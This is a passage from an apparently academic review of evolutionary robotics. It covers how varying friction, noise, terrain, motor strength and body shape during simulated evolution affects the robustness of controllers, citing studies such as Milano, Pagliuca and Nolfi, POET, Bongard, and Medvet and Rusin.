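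If the overfitting account is right, a less flexible controller should be more robust. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMoDe*, assemble controllers from ready-made modules instead of evolving a neural network. The modules include behaviours such as exploring, stopping or moving towards a light, and conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor or the number of neighbouring robots. The design program can choose, combine and tune the modules, but it can't produce a new movement that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. The restriction adds bias, since a task may need a behaviour that no module provides. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) report a swarm experiment in support of the overfitting account. They observed a counterpart of overfitting, which they call overdesign.

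The analogy is imperfect. In the textbook case, training and test examples come from the same distribution, and more training examples reduce the variance. More trials in the same simulator make a controller's score depend less on luck, but they all use the same p₀. The analogy works better if each simulator counts as one training example, drawn from all the simulators the experimenter might reasonably have built. Variance is then how much the evolved controller would change with a different simulator, and Jakobi's random variation provides more examples.

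On this view, flexibility is harmful only when selection is narrow. A flexible network can in principle represent both robust and fragile controllers, but it also offers more ways to raise h that make k large, and selection at p₀ will favor them. An experimenter can restrict the controllers, widen the selection, or do both.

### From tolerance of weight changes to tolerance of physical changes

Some evolutionary algorithms may favour robust controllers even when the physical parameters do not vary. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest this for CMA-ES and xNES, which optimize a distribution of connection weights instead of individual networks. They argue that these algorithms select controllers that tolerate changes to their weights, and that such controllers tend to tolerate changes in their environment too.

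The first step uses the same algebra as the friction example. If the algorithm scores many networks with weights scattered around a network's weight list w, it maximizes their average fitness. Averaging penalizes curvature, so a network on a broad fitness plateau beats one on a slightly higher but narrow peak.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested this with an evolution strategy (ES) whose cloud has a fixed width. They compared it with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects individual networks, and with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. Each method trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, up to a fitness of about 6,000. The researchers then made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each of ten networks per method, and divided the median fitness of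 the copies by that of the original.

The ES networks kept a significantly larger share of their fitness than the others when their weights were changed. The TRPO networks came second, ahead of the genetic algorithm's networks, even when the latter faced only the much smaller mutations they had evolved with. In this test, tolerance of weight changes came from the ES objective, so it is not a general property of evolved networks.

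Unlike that algorithm, CMA-ES and xNES can narrow the cloud around a sharp peak. As the cloud's width approaches zero, its average fitness approaches that of a single network. Lehman and colleagues attribute the effect to the fixed width and leave algorithms with adjustable width to future work. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that as the number of weights grows, ES becomes equivalent to estimating the slope of fitness from small test steps. If so, ES's search is less distinctive than Lehman and colleagues suggest, although this would not change the difference in tolerance they measured.

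For the second step, Pagliuca and Nolfi cite Lehner (2010), *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, which used data on 4,656 yeast strains, each lacking one gene. For each strain, Lehner compared the number of environments in which it grew poorly with the number of second mutations that killed or weakened it. The rank correlation was 0.39, about as high as the correlation between two independent measures of environmental sensitivity, so noise in the data probably hides part of the relationship.

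The result is a weak basis for a claim about robot controllers because it comes from comparing genes within one organism, and deleting a gene is a far more drastic change than adding small random numbers to every weight. Lehner also proposes the opposite direction of causation, in which selection for coping with varied environments produces tolerance of mutations as a by-product. A controller evolved in one constant setting has not undergone that selection.

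There is also no general mathematical link between tolerance to changes in the weights and tolerance to changes in the physical parameters. If fitness is F(w, p), where w is the weights and p is the physical parameters, the first depends on the curvature in w and the second on the curvature in p, and a function can be flat in one direction and steep in the other. Some physical changes are exactly equivalent to changes in the weights. If the motor command is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, motors that are 10% weaker have the same effect as output weights that are 10% smaller. But a slippery floor changes what happens after the command, and in general no fixed change to the weights reproduces that.

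Pagliuca and Nolfi's comparison does not show whether some algorithms evolve controllers that are more robust to physical mismatch. Their pole-balancing task varies the starting state but not the physical parameters. The best average scores on it were 0.61 for xNES and 0.57 for CMA-ES, against 0.34 for a simple evolutionary strategy and 0.19 for NEAT. These scores are absolute, so the differences could come from better search or from greater robustness, and Pagliuca and Nolfi leave separating the two to future research. The ranking of algorithms may matter less on physical robots, where IRIDIA, a laboratory in Brussels, reports that the differences between popular neuro-evolutionary methods seen in simulation practically disappeared.

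The closest test of the second step used controllers trained by gradients. Lee and Yoon compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a modified version that seeks weights that still perform well when changed slightly. After training, they changed the simulated robots' torso mass and the floor friction. With a torso 20% heavier, the two-legged Walker2d's reward fell 84% under ordinary PPO, from 4,957 to 782, but rose slightly under the modified version, from 5,205 to 5,284. With friction reduced by 12%, the one-legged Hopper's reward fell 49% under ordinary PPO and 22% under the modified version. The same reduction hardly affected a third robot, HalfCheetah, under either version.

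These results make the second step more plausible than the yeast data do, but the theory behind them has not been proven for changes in physics. Lee and Yoon's proof connects tolerance of weight changes with tolerance of altered motor commands, and they call the extension to changed laws of motion informal. The proven part also depends on assumptions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which restates it, assumes, among other things, that the random variation in the controller's actions has a fixed size. The amount of flattening is also a poor predictor of the gain. By one measure of sharpness, the flatter version was 55 times less sharp than PPO on HalfCheetah and only 1.6 times less sharp on Hopper. Yet the loss with the heavier torso fell from 20% to 5% on HalfCheetah and from 52% to nothing on Hopper.

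Lehman and colleagues speculate that networks which tolerate weight changes also tolerate noise in the environment. To test this for evolved controllers, an experimenter could run the same evolution strategy at a single p₀ with wide and narrow spreads of weight perturbations, pick networks with equal nominal fitness, and compare how they perform at lower friction.

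## Simulated experiments that vary the environment during evolution

In simulation, experimenters can apply the wider selection that these theories recommend by changing the slope, friction, noise or terrain between trials and selecting controllers on their average score. This usually produces controllers that cope better with new conditions inside the range used in evolution. Most of the experiments do not test controllers outside that range, so they do not show how the controllers would handle a steeper slope or a more slippery floor than any they evolved with.

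### Two poles on a sloping plane

Milano and colleagues vary the slope and friction of the track between trials of their pole-balancing task, along with the cart's starting position and speed and the starting angle and angular speed of each of its two poles. The standard version of the task has a flat, frictionless track. The controller pushes the 1 kg cart along 4.8 metres of track with a force of up to 10 newtons, and can change the force 100 times per second.

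The network receives the slope, the friction, the cart's position and the two pole angles, but no speeds. A single reading does not distinguish a falling pole from one swinging back up through the same angle. The network's ten internal neurons have feedback connections, so it can in principle compute the speeds from successive readings.

A trial lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if a pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart leaves the track. Fitness is the share of the 1,000 steps that the controller completes, averaged over N trials. An average of 0.7 could come from a controller that balances the poles to the end in 70% of conditions, or from one that always drops them after 700 steps.

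Milano and colleagues compared three schedules for changing the environmental conditions during evolution. They described the conditions of each trial with eight numbers and drew one set of conditions per trial. They either kept these sets for the whole run, redrew them every generation, or redrew them every 100 generations. They then tested the evolved controllers on the same 1,000 random conditions. These conditions were new to the controllers but came from the ranges used in evolution, so no test slope exceeded 15 degrees.

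Each run was limited to 50 million trials, so testing each controller more times left fewer generations. The table gives the average test score over ten runs, using the mutation rate and selection noise that Milano and colleagues found worked best in each case.

| Trials per controller | Same table throughout | New table every generation | New table every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | not reported |
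| 25 | not reported | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Evolution fails almost completely with one trial per controller. With 25 trials and a table that is occasionally replaced, the controllers balance the poles for three quarters of the available time in conditions they have not encountered before. A table that is never replaced needs about 200 rows to produce nearly as good a result, and at 300 rows the score falls because too few generations remain.

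Changing the table every 100 generations was better than both alternatives by a statistically significant margin, and it remained better when Milano and colleagues doubled the budget. In a separate series with ten runs per interval, scores did not differ detectably among intervals of 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 generations, but they were worse with longer intervals or a new table every generation.

Part of the advantage could come from needing fewer tests. While the table stays the same, parents keep their old scores and only the offspring need testing. Changing the table every generation means retesting the parents too, which doubles the tests per generation, so the same total number of tests covers half as many generations. But changing the table every 100 generations also gave the best results when all runs lasted 5,000 generations, so the saving in tests cannot be the whole explanation.

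Milano and colleagues propose that a population needs both changes to the table and time to adapt to them. A new table changes which controllers score well, so a population that has stopped improving starts to change again. If the next table arrives one generation later, useful mutations have no time to spread. To test this, they compared the best controller with its ancestor from 100 generations earlier and counted the conditions in which only one of them succeeded. Lineages changed most when the table changed every 100 generations, and runs with more change tended to end with better controllers (a rank correlation of 0.52). This is weak evidence that the change caused the improvement, because every newly solved condition counts as a change, so a lineage that improves more will score higher on this measure whatever made it improve.

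They also checked whether some tables happen to produce a skill that the others do not. They took populations from several stages of evolution, made a hundred copies of each, and let every copy evolve for 500 generations with a different table. All the tables produced similar gains early on and small gains later, so a few lucky tables are an unlikely explanation.

Periodically redrawing the physical parameters also helps in gradient-based training. In *GzDRL* (2026), a controller for a quadrotor that balances a pendulum earned an average reward of 643 when the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response changed every ten training episodes, compared with 440 when they stayed fixed during training. In that test, too, the parameters stayed within the training range, which was within 10% of their nominal values.

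### The environmental variation matrix

Pagliuca and Nolfi turned the approach into a general procedure. The experimenter chooses which conditions vary and over what ranges, the number of episodes E in which each candidate is tested, and a renewal rate F. With F = 0.1, the conditions change every ten generations.

1. Fill an "environmental variation matrix" with random values. It has one row per episode and one column per variable condition.
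2. Test every candidate of the generation on all E rows and take the average as its fitness.
3. Test the best candidate of the generation on a second matrix, which stays the same for the whole run and plays no part in reproduction.
4. Produce the next generation, and retest any parents that survive into it.
5. After 1/F generations, refill the first matrix.
6. When the budget runs out, return the candidate with the best score on the second matrix.

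All candidates in a generation share one matrix because otherwise a mediocre controller that started from easy positions could beat a better controller that started from hard ones. A controller that happens to suit the current rows may still win for a few generations, but it will probably lose its lead when the matrix is refilled with new rows.

The winner's score is still slightly inflated because step 6 picks the highest of thousands of test scores. If fitness ranges from 0 to 1 and the second matrix has 500 rows, the standard error of one score is at most 0.022, so the winner's score could be too high by a few hundredths.

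Pagliuca and Nolfi first applied the procedure to their pole-balancing task, which is harder than the standard version because the second pole is longer. Only the starting state varies, and its ranges were the same in the test as during evolution. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and renewal rate 40 times and evaluated each candidate over 20 episodes. The table includes sNES, a simpler relative of xNES that treats the connection weights as independent.

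| Algorithm | Never renewed | Every 100 generations | Every 25 | Every 10 | Every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (μ+μ) strategy | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| CMA-ES | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| xNES | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| sNES | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| NEAT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Renewing the conditions helps every algorithm except NEAT, but the best rate depends on the algorithm. Moderate renewal is clearly best for CMA-ES and for the simple strategy, which resembles the one Milano and colleagues used. A new matrix every generation is best for sNES and does no harm for xNES. Pagliuca and Nolfi point out that algorithms which estimate a direction of improvement across generations also average over the successive matrices. That could explain why xNES and sNES tolerate constant change, but CMA-ES works in a similar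 way and does not tolerate it.

Performance also peaks over a broad range of episode counts. With a new matrix every generation, xNES scored 0.09 with one episode, 0.57 with 20, 0.61 with 100 and 0.52 with 1,000. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that about 50 episodes are enough for any of the algorithms. That number suits xNES and CMA-ES better than the simple strategy, which scored 0.21 with ten episodes and 0.12 with 50.

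The budget of 32 million trials includes the 500 that each generation uses to test its best candidate on the second matrix, which probably raises the optimal number of episodes per candidate. In earlier experiments with a similar network, xNES used 19 candidates per generation. At that size, a generation takes 519 trials with one episode per candidate and 2,400 with a hundred, so a hundredfold increase in episodes takes less than five times as many trials. Extra episodes would increase the trials per generation by a larger factor if the best candidate were tested less often.

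The other two tasks compare algorithms but include no runs with fixed conditions, so their results don't measure how much the variation contributed. In the car-racing task, a network steers and accelerates a simulated car for about 200 seconds from a random place on the circuit. The car, the circuit and the grip of the road stay the same throughout evolution and testing. Each candidate drives only three episodes, and the score is the distance in metres, reduced for leaving the track or spinning. The best controllers from CMA-ES and xNES scored 5,078 and 5,047, compared with 4,659 for Inferno, the best human-written driver for that circuit, and 4,581 for the best NEAT controller.

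In the swarm task, ten identical robots collect food and carry it to a nest whose position varies. CMA-ES, xNES and sNES did better than the simple strategy and NEAT. The most effective swarms formed a moving loop that kept one end on the nest while the other swept slowly through the arena. In other swarms, a few robots stayed at the nest as beacons for the rest. Both behaviours worked from all the tested starting positions, which again came from the range used in evolution.

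An earlier comparison shows why the score reached during evolution is a poor guide to robustness. In *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2018) evolved pole-balancing controllers on either eight fixed starting states or eight random ones, then tested them all on 1,000 random states.

| Algorithm | Fixed starts: in evolution | Fixed starts: in test | Random starts: in evolution | Random starts: in test |
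|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Simple (μ+μ) strategy | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| NEAT | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| CoSyNE | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The fixed-start xNES controllers scored perfectly during evolution and the random-start ones did not, but the random-start controllers scored higher in the test. For CoSyNE, which evolves each connection weight in its own subpopulation, random starts made no difference to the test score. Much of the test lay outside the starting states that the fixed-start controllers had evolved with. Each of the eight fixed states had only one nonzero variable, and two of the six variables were zero in all eight, whereas all six were usually nonzero in the test.

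### How much variation evolution tolerates

If conditions vary too much, a candidate's score depends more on its luck than on its quality, and selection becomes a lottery. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, measure how close a run is to that point. They test all s candidates of a generation twice, under independently drawn conditions, and rank them each time. If r₁(i) and r₂(i) are the two ranks of candidate i, the impact of the variation is

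I = (1/s) Σ |r₁(i) − r₂(i)| / (s − 1).

I is zero if both rankings agree. If the rankings are pure chance, it is about 1/3, the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1. The share of the ranking that still reflects quality is then

signal = (1/3 − I) / (1/3).

Carvalho and Nolfi applied the measure to five simulated robots that learn to hop or walk, using an evolution strategy with a fixed spread of weights. At the start of each trial, they shifted the joints by random angles with a spread of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The signal was 25% for the one-legged hopper and 3% for the humanoid. With 40 candidates, a signal of 25% means a candidate moves by almost ten places between two rankings, compared with 13 by chance alone. Even so, evolution found effective gaits for every robot except the humanoid. When they reduced the spread of the joint shifts to 0.03 radians,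 most humanoid runs also succeeded.

Evolution can work with such poor rankings partly because this algorithm uses the results of all candidates, not just the best one, to estimate which way to change the weights. Many of the individual errors cancel in that estimate.

Evaluating each candidate over more episodes makes the ranking more reliable, but it does not always produce better controllers. Carvalho and Nolfi compared one, two, three, five and ten episodes, and gave the runs with more episodes a proportionally larger budget. With more episodes, performance improved for the hopper, the four-legged ant and the humanoid, did not improve for HalfCheetah, and got worse for the two-legged walker. Carvalho and Nolfi suspect that averaging over many episodes favours cautious gaits that avoid bad failures but are slow.

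#### Starting posture and motor noise

Carvalho and Nolfi then added random errors to the motor commands at every step in experiments with the hopper, HalfCheetah and the ant. They did not vary sensor noise, friction or terrain. Evolution tolerated large motor errors much better than large differences in starting posture. According to Carvalho and Nolfi, a robot can correct motor errors as they build up, and selection favors controllers that do so. A bad starting posture affects the robot immediately, then has no further influence on what can be learned from the trial.

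These experiments tested robustness partly outside the conditions of evolution. The controllers evolved with a posture spread of 0.03 and were tested with a spread of 0.1 and at ten levels of motor noise from 0.01 to 0.55. Nine of these levels were higher than the evolution level for controllers that had evolved at 0.01, and five were higher for those that had evolved at 0.3. Controllers that evolved with strong noise did better in this test. Because the noise level is a physical parameter, this is evidence of robustness to a mismatch between training and test, but only in the parameter that the experimenters had already raised during evolution.

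Controllers evolved to be robust can perform worse when conditions hardly vary. In the friction example in the previous section, the generalist scores lower than the specialist at the nominal setting. Carvalho and Nolfi found the opposite in one case. When the reward included a bonus for every step spent upright, controllers evolved at a noise level of 0.3 beat those evolved at 0.01, even when both were tested at 0.01. Most of the controllers evolved at 0.01 had learned to stand still and collect the bonus. Strong noise makes standing still less safe, so walking was more likely to evolve. When the reward was based mainly on distance, the noise level made no detectable difference to the ant's ordinary test score.

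The friction example holds only if evolution finds the best specialist. In practice it often doesn't, and varying the environment can then improve nominal fitness as well. These controllers also evolved with a constant noise level but still worked when the noise almost vanished, so they did not depend on it. This qualifies Jakobi's warning about constant strong noise.

Carvalho and Nolfi found that starting with little noise and increasing it, either within each trial or over the generations, worked no better than keeping the noise constant, although they had expected it to help.

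### Choosing conditions by difficulty

A schedule that follows the clock may raise the difficulty before the population is ready, or long after. Milano and Nolfi (2021), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Embodied Agents*, instead let the population's own results determine the conditions. For the first tenth of a run, they choose conditions at random and record how well recent candidates did in each. They rescale these results so that q = 0 for the condition with the worst results and q = 1 for the one with the best. From then on, episode e of E uses a random condition whose q lies between

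g((e − 1)/E) and g(e/E).

With g(x) = x, each candidate is tested on conditions spread evenly from hard to easy. Using g(x) = x³ makes hard conditions more common, so that five out of ten episodes use conditions with q below 0.5³ = 0.125.

They compared this with random choice on two tasks, with ten runs per method. In pole balancing, only the starting state varied. In the other task, a two-legged walker crossed five obstacles in a row, each a small or large stump, a staircase up or down, or a hole. The tests used random conditions from the same sets. On both tasks, favouring hard conditions gave significantly better average scores than random choice. In pole balancing, the evenly spread version also beat random choice, and x³ did better than x² or x⁴.

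The even spread works because, as Milano and Nolfi note, it gives all candidates conditions of similar difficulty, so luck affects their ranking less. Pagliuca and Nolfi's shared matrix achieves much the same with less computation. Milano and Nolfi's random method drew new conditions for each episode instead of sharing them, so their experiment does not show whether an even spread would beat a shared matrix. The further gain from hard conditions is better evidence for the curriculum itself.

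Favouring hard conditions shifts selection from expected fitness partway towards worst-case fitness. This can go too far if some conditions are impossible, and Pagliuca and Nolfi think no controller could balance the poles from certain starting states. The population gains nothing from trials on those states, which may be why x⁴ did worse than x³. The method also needs a record for every condition. Five values for each of six variables make 15,625 conditions, and adding slope and friction would raise that to 390,625.

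The best training distribution depends on whether controllers are tested inside or outside the training range. In *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization*, Barba, Yaman and Iacca (2024) tested controllers for a two-legged walker on leg sizes inside the training range and, separately, on sizes outside it. Inside the range, controllers trained on a uniform distribution had a median score of 254, compared with 219 for those trained mostly on sizes near the edges, so uniform training did better there if higher scores are better. Outside the range, training mostly near the edges was significantly better than every other distribution they tried, but its median score was only 36.

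### Terrains that evolve with the walkers

Wang and colleagues introduced the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) in 2019. It creates new conditions during the run instead of choosing from a fixed set. POET starts with a walker on flat ground. When the walker does well enough, POET makes altered copies of the terrain, such as ones with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It keeps the copies that are neither too easy nor too hard and that differ from earlier terrains. Each terrain has its own walker, but a better-performing walker from another terrain can replace it.

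In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) tested how well varying the terrain during evolution prepares walkers for new terrain. The walkers' leg sizes evolved along with their controllers, so the results concern both. They compared their version of POET, in which each terrain had a population of 192 walkers, with evolution on flat ground only and with a hand-made rotation. In the rotation, one population spent five generations each on flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs, then repeated the cycle. Whenever a walker scored 150 on one of the four difficult terrains, that terrain became harder. Every method had the same number of evaluations and ten runs.

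On new flat terrain, the POET and flat-ground populations beat the rotation. On new terrain with small obstacles, all three were similar, and on the most difficult terrain the rotation was best. A second test made the populations' own training terrains harder in steps. POET was ahead on the original terrains and after one change, but the rotation was ahead after eight. The ranking therefore reversed as the test moved further from the conditions of evolution.

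Stensby and colleagues explain the result by how often the ground changed. In the rotation, a walker that fails on one of five terrains is soon eliminated, so slow, careful gaits survive even though they reduce speed on flat ground. Walkers evolved in the rotation scored fairly low everywhere. A POET population can stay on one terrain for a long time and specialize. Milano and Nolfi similarly argue that POET's solutions fit particular conditions and do not necessarily work in others.

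The comparison is not quite fair to POET, which divides its evaluations among up to 20 populations, while the rotation uses them all on one. Stensby and colleagues report that their runs were too short for POET to reach very difficult terrain. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) presents a later method, based on reinforcement learning, that solves terrains of comparable difficulty with a fraction of the computing. Stensby and colleagues' experiment supports frequent change over long stays on one terrain, but it has no group that evolved on randomly chosen terrain, so Milano and Nolfi's experiment is the better source for a direct comparison between random conditions and a curriculum. Both experiments varied the shape of the ground but not its friction, so neither tested controllers on slippery ground.

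### Changing the laws of motion during a run

*Time to Play* (Templier, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated robots strong motors at first, then gradually weakened the motors on a schedule without altering the body. This imitated how animals become weaker for their weight as they grow, because muscle force increases with the square of body length and mass with its cube.

They used MAP-Elites and divided each run into 100 phases. After each phase, they multiplied the torque of all motors by a new factor, retested the whole repertoire, and continued from the controllers that kept a cell. All schedules used the standard factor of 1 for the last ten phases. The first two result columns give the best controller's score for speed. The third gives the percentage of cells filled in a task where a four-legged robot has to reach as many places around it as possible. All figures are medians.

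| Motor strength during the run | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant, cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | 7,857 | 3,103 | 39% |
| Falling from 1.5 to 1 | 9,202 | 4,116 | 66% |
| Rising from 0.5 to 1 | 9,076 | 3,099 | 58% |
| Rising from 0.7 to 1.4, then falling to 1 | 9,123 | 3,610 | 63% |
| Random between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7,943 | 3,602 | 53% |

Controllers evolved with constant motor strength did worst or nearly worst in every task, even though they were tested with the same motors they had used throughout evolution. Gradually reducing motor strength worked significantly better than varying it randomly in all three tasks, so the order of the conditions mattered here. Templier and colleagues suggest that strong motors make many movements possible early on, and that evolution can later refine these movements for weaker motors.

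They also checked whether the repeated retesting was responsible, since it removes controllers from the repertoire and makes room for others. They kept the strength constant and deleted 5%, 10% or 50% of the repertoire at random after each phase. The falling schedule still did better in every task.

These results concern how well evolution searches, not how well controllers withstand a mismatch, because the final test always used standard motors. Templier and colleagues suggest that the rising schedule could supply controllers for worn robots with weak motors, but they did not test this. There is some sign of fragility under the falling schedule, where each retest reduced the share of filled cells by 5 to 10 percentage points, although the motors lost only about half a percent of their strength between phases. Weaker motors may not be the only cause, since a retest also removes controllers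 whose first score was lucky and merges those that now behave alike. Retesting the same repertoire at both the old and new strengths would separate the effect of weaker motors from that of retesting itself.

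## Simulated experiments that change the robot's body

A mismatch also arises when the robot's body changes, for example through damage or faulty assembly. Controllers that evolve on many bodies can cope better with new ones, but usually perform worse on any single body. It is less clear whether they also cope better with ice, wind or weak gravity, because few experiments have varied the body during training and then changed the surroundings in the test.

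### A few blocks too many or too few

*Impact of Morphology Variations on Evolved Neural Controllers for Modular Robots* (Medvet and Rusin, 2023) measures how much speed a robot loses when its body differs slightly from the one its controller evolved with. The simulated robots are flat assemblies of soft square blocks, called voxels, that expand and contract to move the robot along the ground. If such robots assembled themselves, a block could easily end up missing or in the wrong place.

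The experiment used three body plans: a biped with a horizontal trunk, a comb with four legs, and a rectangular worm. Each came in a small version of 10 or 11 voxels and a large one of 40 or 44. Every voxel contained a copy of the same neural network, which had 117 weights. The network received the voxel's current area, its velocity, whether it was touching the ground, and one number from each neighbouring voxel. It returned a command to expand or contract and one number for each neighbour. Because the copies are identical, the same controller can run on a body with any number of voxels.

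Medvet and Rusin evolved ten controllers for each body and tested each one, unaltered, on randomly modified versions of that body. They added or removed one to three voxels in the small robots and two to six in the large ones. The loss of speed ranged from about 55% for the large comb to about 70% for the small biped. In the small robots, changing a single voxel caused most of the loss, and changing two or three added little more.

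When Medvet and Rusin evolved fresh controllers for the new bodies, the robots moved almost as fast as the originals, so the bodies themselves did not cause the loss. Medvet and Rusin attribute it to timing. The small biped's soft body bounces with a particular rhythm, the controller evolved to exploit that rhythm, and one extra voxel changes it. Bodies can also adapt to controllers. In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), evolution found better robot bodies when the controller stayed fixed than when it changed along with the body, partly because the bodies adapted to the fixed controller.

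The old controllers were still good starting points for further evolution. Medvet and Rusin removed or added one voxel in the small robots, then started a new evolutionary run in which half the population was random networks and half was the old controller and its mutated copies. For the biped and the worm, the best controller at the start of this run moved the robot about as fast as the best one evolved from random networks after 5,000 evaluations. A controller that performs poorly on a changed body can therefore be very few mutations away from one that works.

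All the robots used the same type of controller, so these losses compare only body plans and sizes. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, review networks built from repeated copies of one module. They suggest that such a module may keep a robot moving after it loses limbs, because the module has learned to work in many positions in the body. The voxel robots have this kind of controller and still lost more than half their speed. One difference is that the review's examples of transfer to unfamiliar bodies involve modules trained on several bodies, whereas each of Medvet and Rusin's controllers had evolved on one.

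### Robots whose ancestors had no legs

In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior* (2011), Bongard changed the body during evolution. His simulated robots had to reach a light 20 metres away. In the first phase, a robot started each trial with a legless, eel-like body, grew legs as it moved, and stood upright by the end. Once a controller succeeded, a second phase began, with the legs complete after two thirds of the trial. In the third phase they were complete after one third, and in the fourth the robot had upright legs from the start.

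Bongard compared this design with four others, all of which ended with the same upright robot:

- robots with upright legs throughout evolution;
- robots whose legs started out horizontal and became steeper from phase to phase, but did not move to a new posture during a trial;
- robots that always had legs and rose from a lying to a standing posture during the trial;
- robots that gained legs from phase to phase, but kept the same body during a trial.

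He tested every design on a four-legged and a six-legged robot, with the light in five directions, from straight ahead to 45 degrees to the left. He ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 5,000 runs.

Bongard measured robustness by running each successful controller another 100 times on the upright robot with small random disturbances and recording the average percentage loss of performance. Controllers whose ancestors had been tested on robots that grew legs during the trial were more robust than those that had evolved on an unchanging body. They also took fewer evaluations to evolve, whereas varying the environment usually increases the computation needed.

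The controllers had evolved without such disturbances, so the test was a mismatch, but a mild one, because the ground, gravity and the robot's body stayed the same. Every run also stopped at its first success, so the test compared controllers that had only just learned the task. Longer evolution on the upright body might have widened the difference or removed it.

Bongard's explanation, which he presents as a conjecture, is that the ancestors had to reach the light under a wider range of relations between motor commands and sensor readings. The same command has different effects on a stub and on a full-length leg, and a disturbance also changes what the sensors register after a command. A controller that copes with changes in leg length may therefore also cope with disturbances. Bongard found no increase in the networks' modularity, which ruled out one alternative explanation.

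Another possible explanation is the gait itself. Robots with legless ancestors still propelled themselves mainly with the spine, and in one typical six-legged robot some of the legs did not move at all. Such a gait might be steadier regardless of the robot's ancestry. Comparing these robots with ones that relied equally on the spine but whose ancestors had always had legs would help separate the two explanations.

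Changing the body could also slow evolution. Robots that gained legs only between phases took longer to reach the light than robots with legs throughout. At each transition, the controllers received sensor readings that were new to them, and fitness collapsed. When the legs grew during the trial, the controllers had already handled every stage of growth, so each new phase disrupted them less. With this design, the six-legged robot learned faster than the fixed-body version in all five tasks, but the four-legged robot did so only in the hardest.

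### Bodies that grow from generation to generation

Growth between generations can work if the steps are small. In *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, Benureau and Tani (2022) evolved gaits for a two-dimensional starfish robot with six tentacles. In their main experiment, the robots started at half their adult size, grew slightly in each of the next 2,000 generations, and stayed at adult size for another 2,000. Their strength and mass also grew, starting at a quarter and an eighth of their adult values.

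Over 100 runs, these robots moved significantly farther as adults than robots that had been adults throughout. The small bodies did not make the task easier, since robots that evolved only at a small size did no better than adults. Benureau and Tani attribute the gain mainly to wider exploration. Each change of size altered which gaits worked best, so the population could not settle on an early solution. During the first 2,000 generations, the line of descent leading to the best robot moved over four times as far through the space of possible gaits as it did without growth. Light or strong starting bodies also made it easier to discover rolling, a fast gait that often persisted as the robots became heavier or weaker.

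Robots that started at full size with extra mass or weak muscles were not significantly better as adults. Growth within each 60-second trial also did not improve the gaits, which is the opposite of Bongard's result. Benureau and Tani suggest that growth between generations may have failed in Bongard's experiment because the robots changed abruptly between four body plans, but the two studies also used different robots, tasks and measures of success.

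A better search does not imply a more robust controller, as with the gradually weakening motors in the previous section. Benureau and Tani did not test their adult robots with altered parameters.

Naya-Varela and colleagues evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot whose legs grow from 10 cm to 17.5 cm during a 300-generation run. Growth starts at the beginning of the run and ends between generations 20 and 120, depending on the schedule. Robots on the best schedule, which ended growth at generation 60, walked significantly farther than robots with full-length legs throughout, and the best of them covered 2.14 metres in three seconds, compared with 1.78. Growth that ended at generation 80 or 100 also helped. With faster growth, or with growth that lasted until generation 120, the improvement was not statistically significant.

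In a second kind of development, the legs had their full length from the start, but the joints could initially turn through only half their final range. Widening the range over the generations gave no significant improvement under any schedule. *Some Experiments on the influence of Problem Hardness in Morphological Development* (2020) compares walking robots with four, six and eight legs and finds that development seems to help more as the task becomes harder to learn, which may be one reason results differ between experiments.

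To test robustness, Naya-Varela and colleagues took the best controller from each of 20 runs and increased or decreased the leg length or the maximum joint range by 5% and 10%. Nearly all the median scores stayed between 80% and 100% of the controllers' original fitness. Controllers evolved with either kind of development did not keep a visibly larger share of their fitness than those evolved with a fixed body. The controllers that had evolved with growing legs still walked farther on the altered bodies, but only because they had walked farther on the original one.

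This result conflicts with Bongard's less than it seems to. The only input to Naya-Varela and colleagues' networks is a sine wave that keeps time. The controllers receive no sensor readings, so they cannot respond to a changed leg or benefit from exposure to different sensor readings during evolution. The robots' legs also stopped growing long before the test. If growth ends at generation 60, the legs are within 10% of their final length for only the last 14 generations of growth. The population then evolves for 240 generations with one leg length, with no selection for the ability to handle any other. Legs longer than 17.5 cm never occur during evolution.

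An experimenter could distinguish between these possibilities by adding sensors to the same robot and testing the controllers when growth ends (generation 60) and when the run ends (generation 300). If the controllers are robust in the first test but not in the second, they lost their robustness after growth ended.

### One controller for many bodies

Evolution can cycle through different bodies until the end of the run, so that the controller stays able to control them. Triebold and Yaman (2023) do this in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, using sets of 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies. Each set is a grid of combinations of two body measurements, such as the lengths of the upper and lower legs. The network receives no information about which body it is controlling, and its weights do not change during a trial.

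The procedure also divides the set when no single controller can handle all of it:

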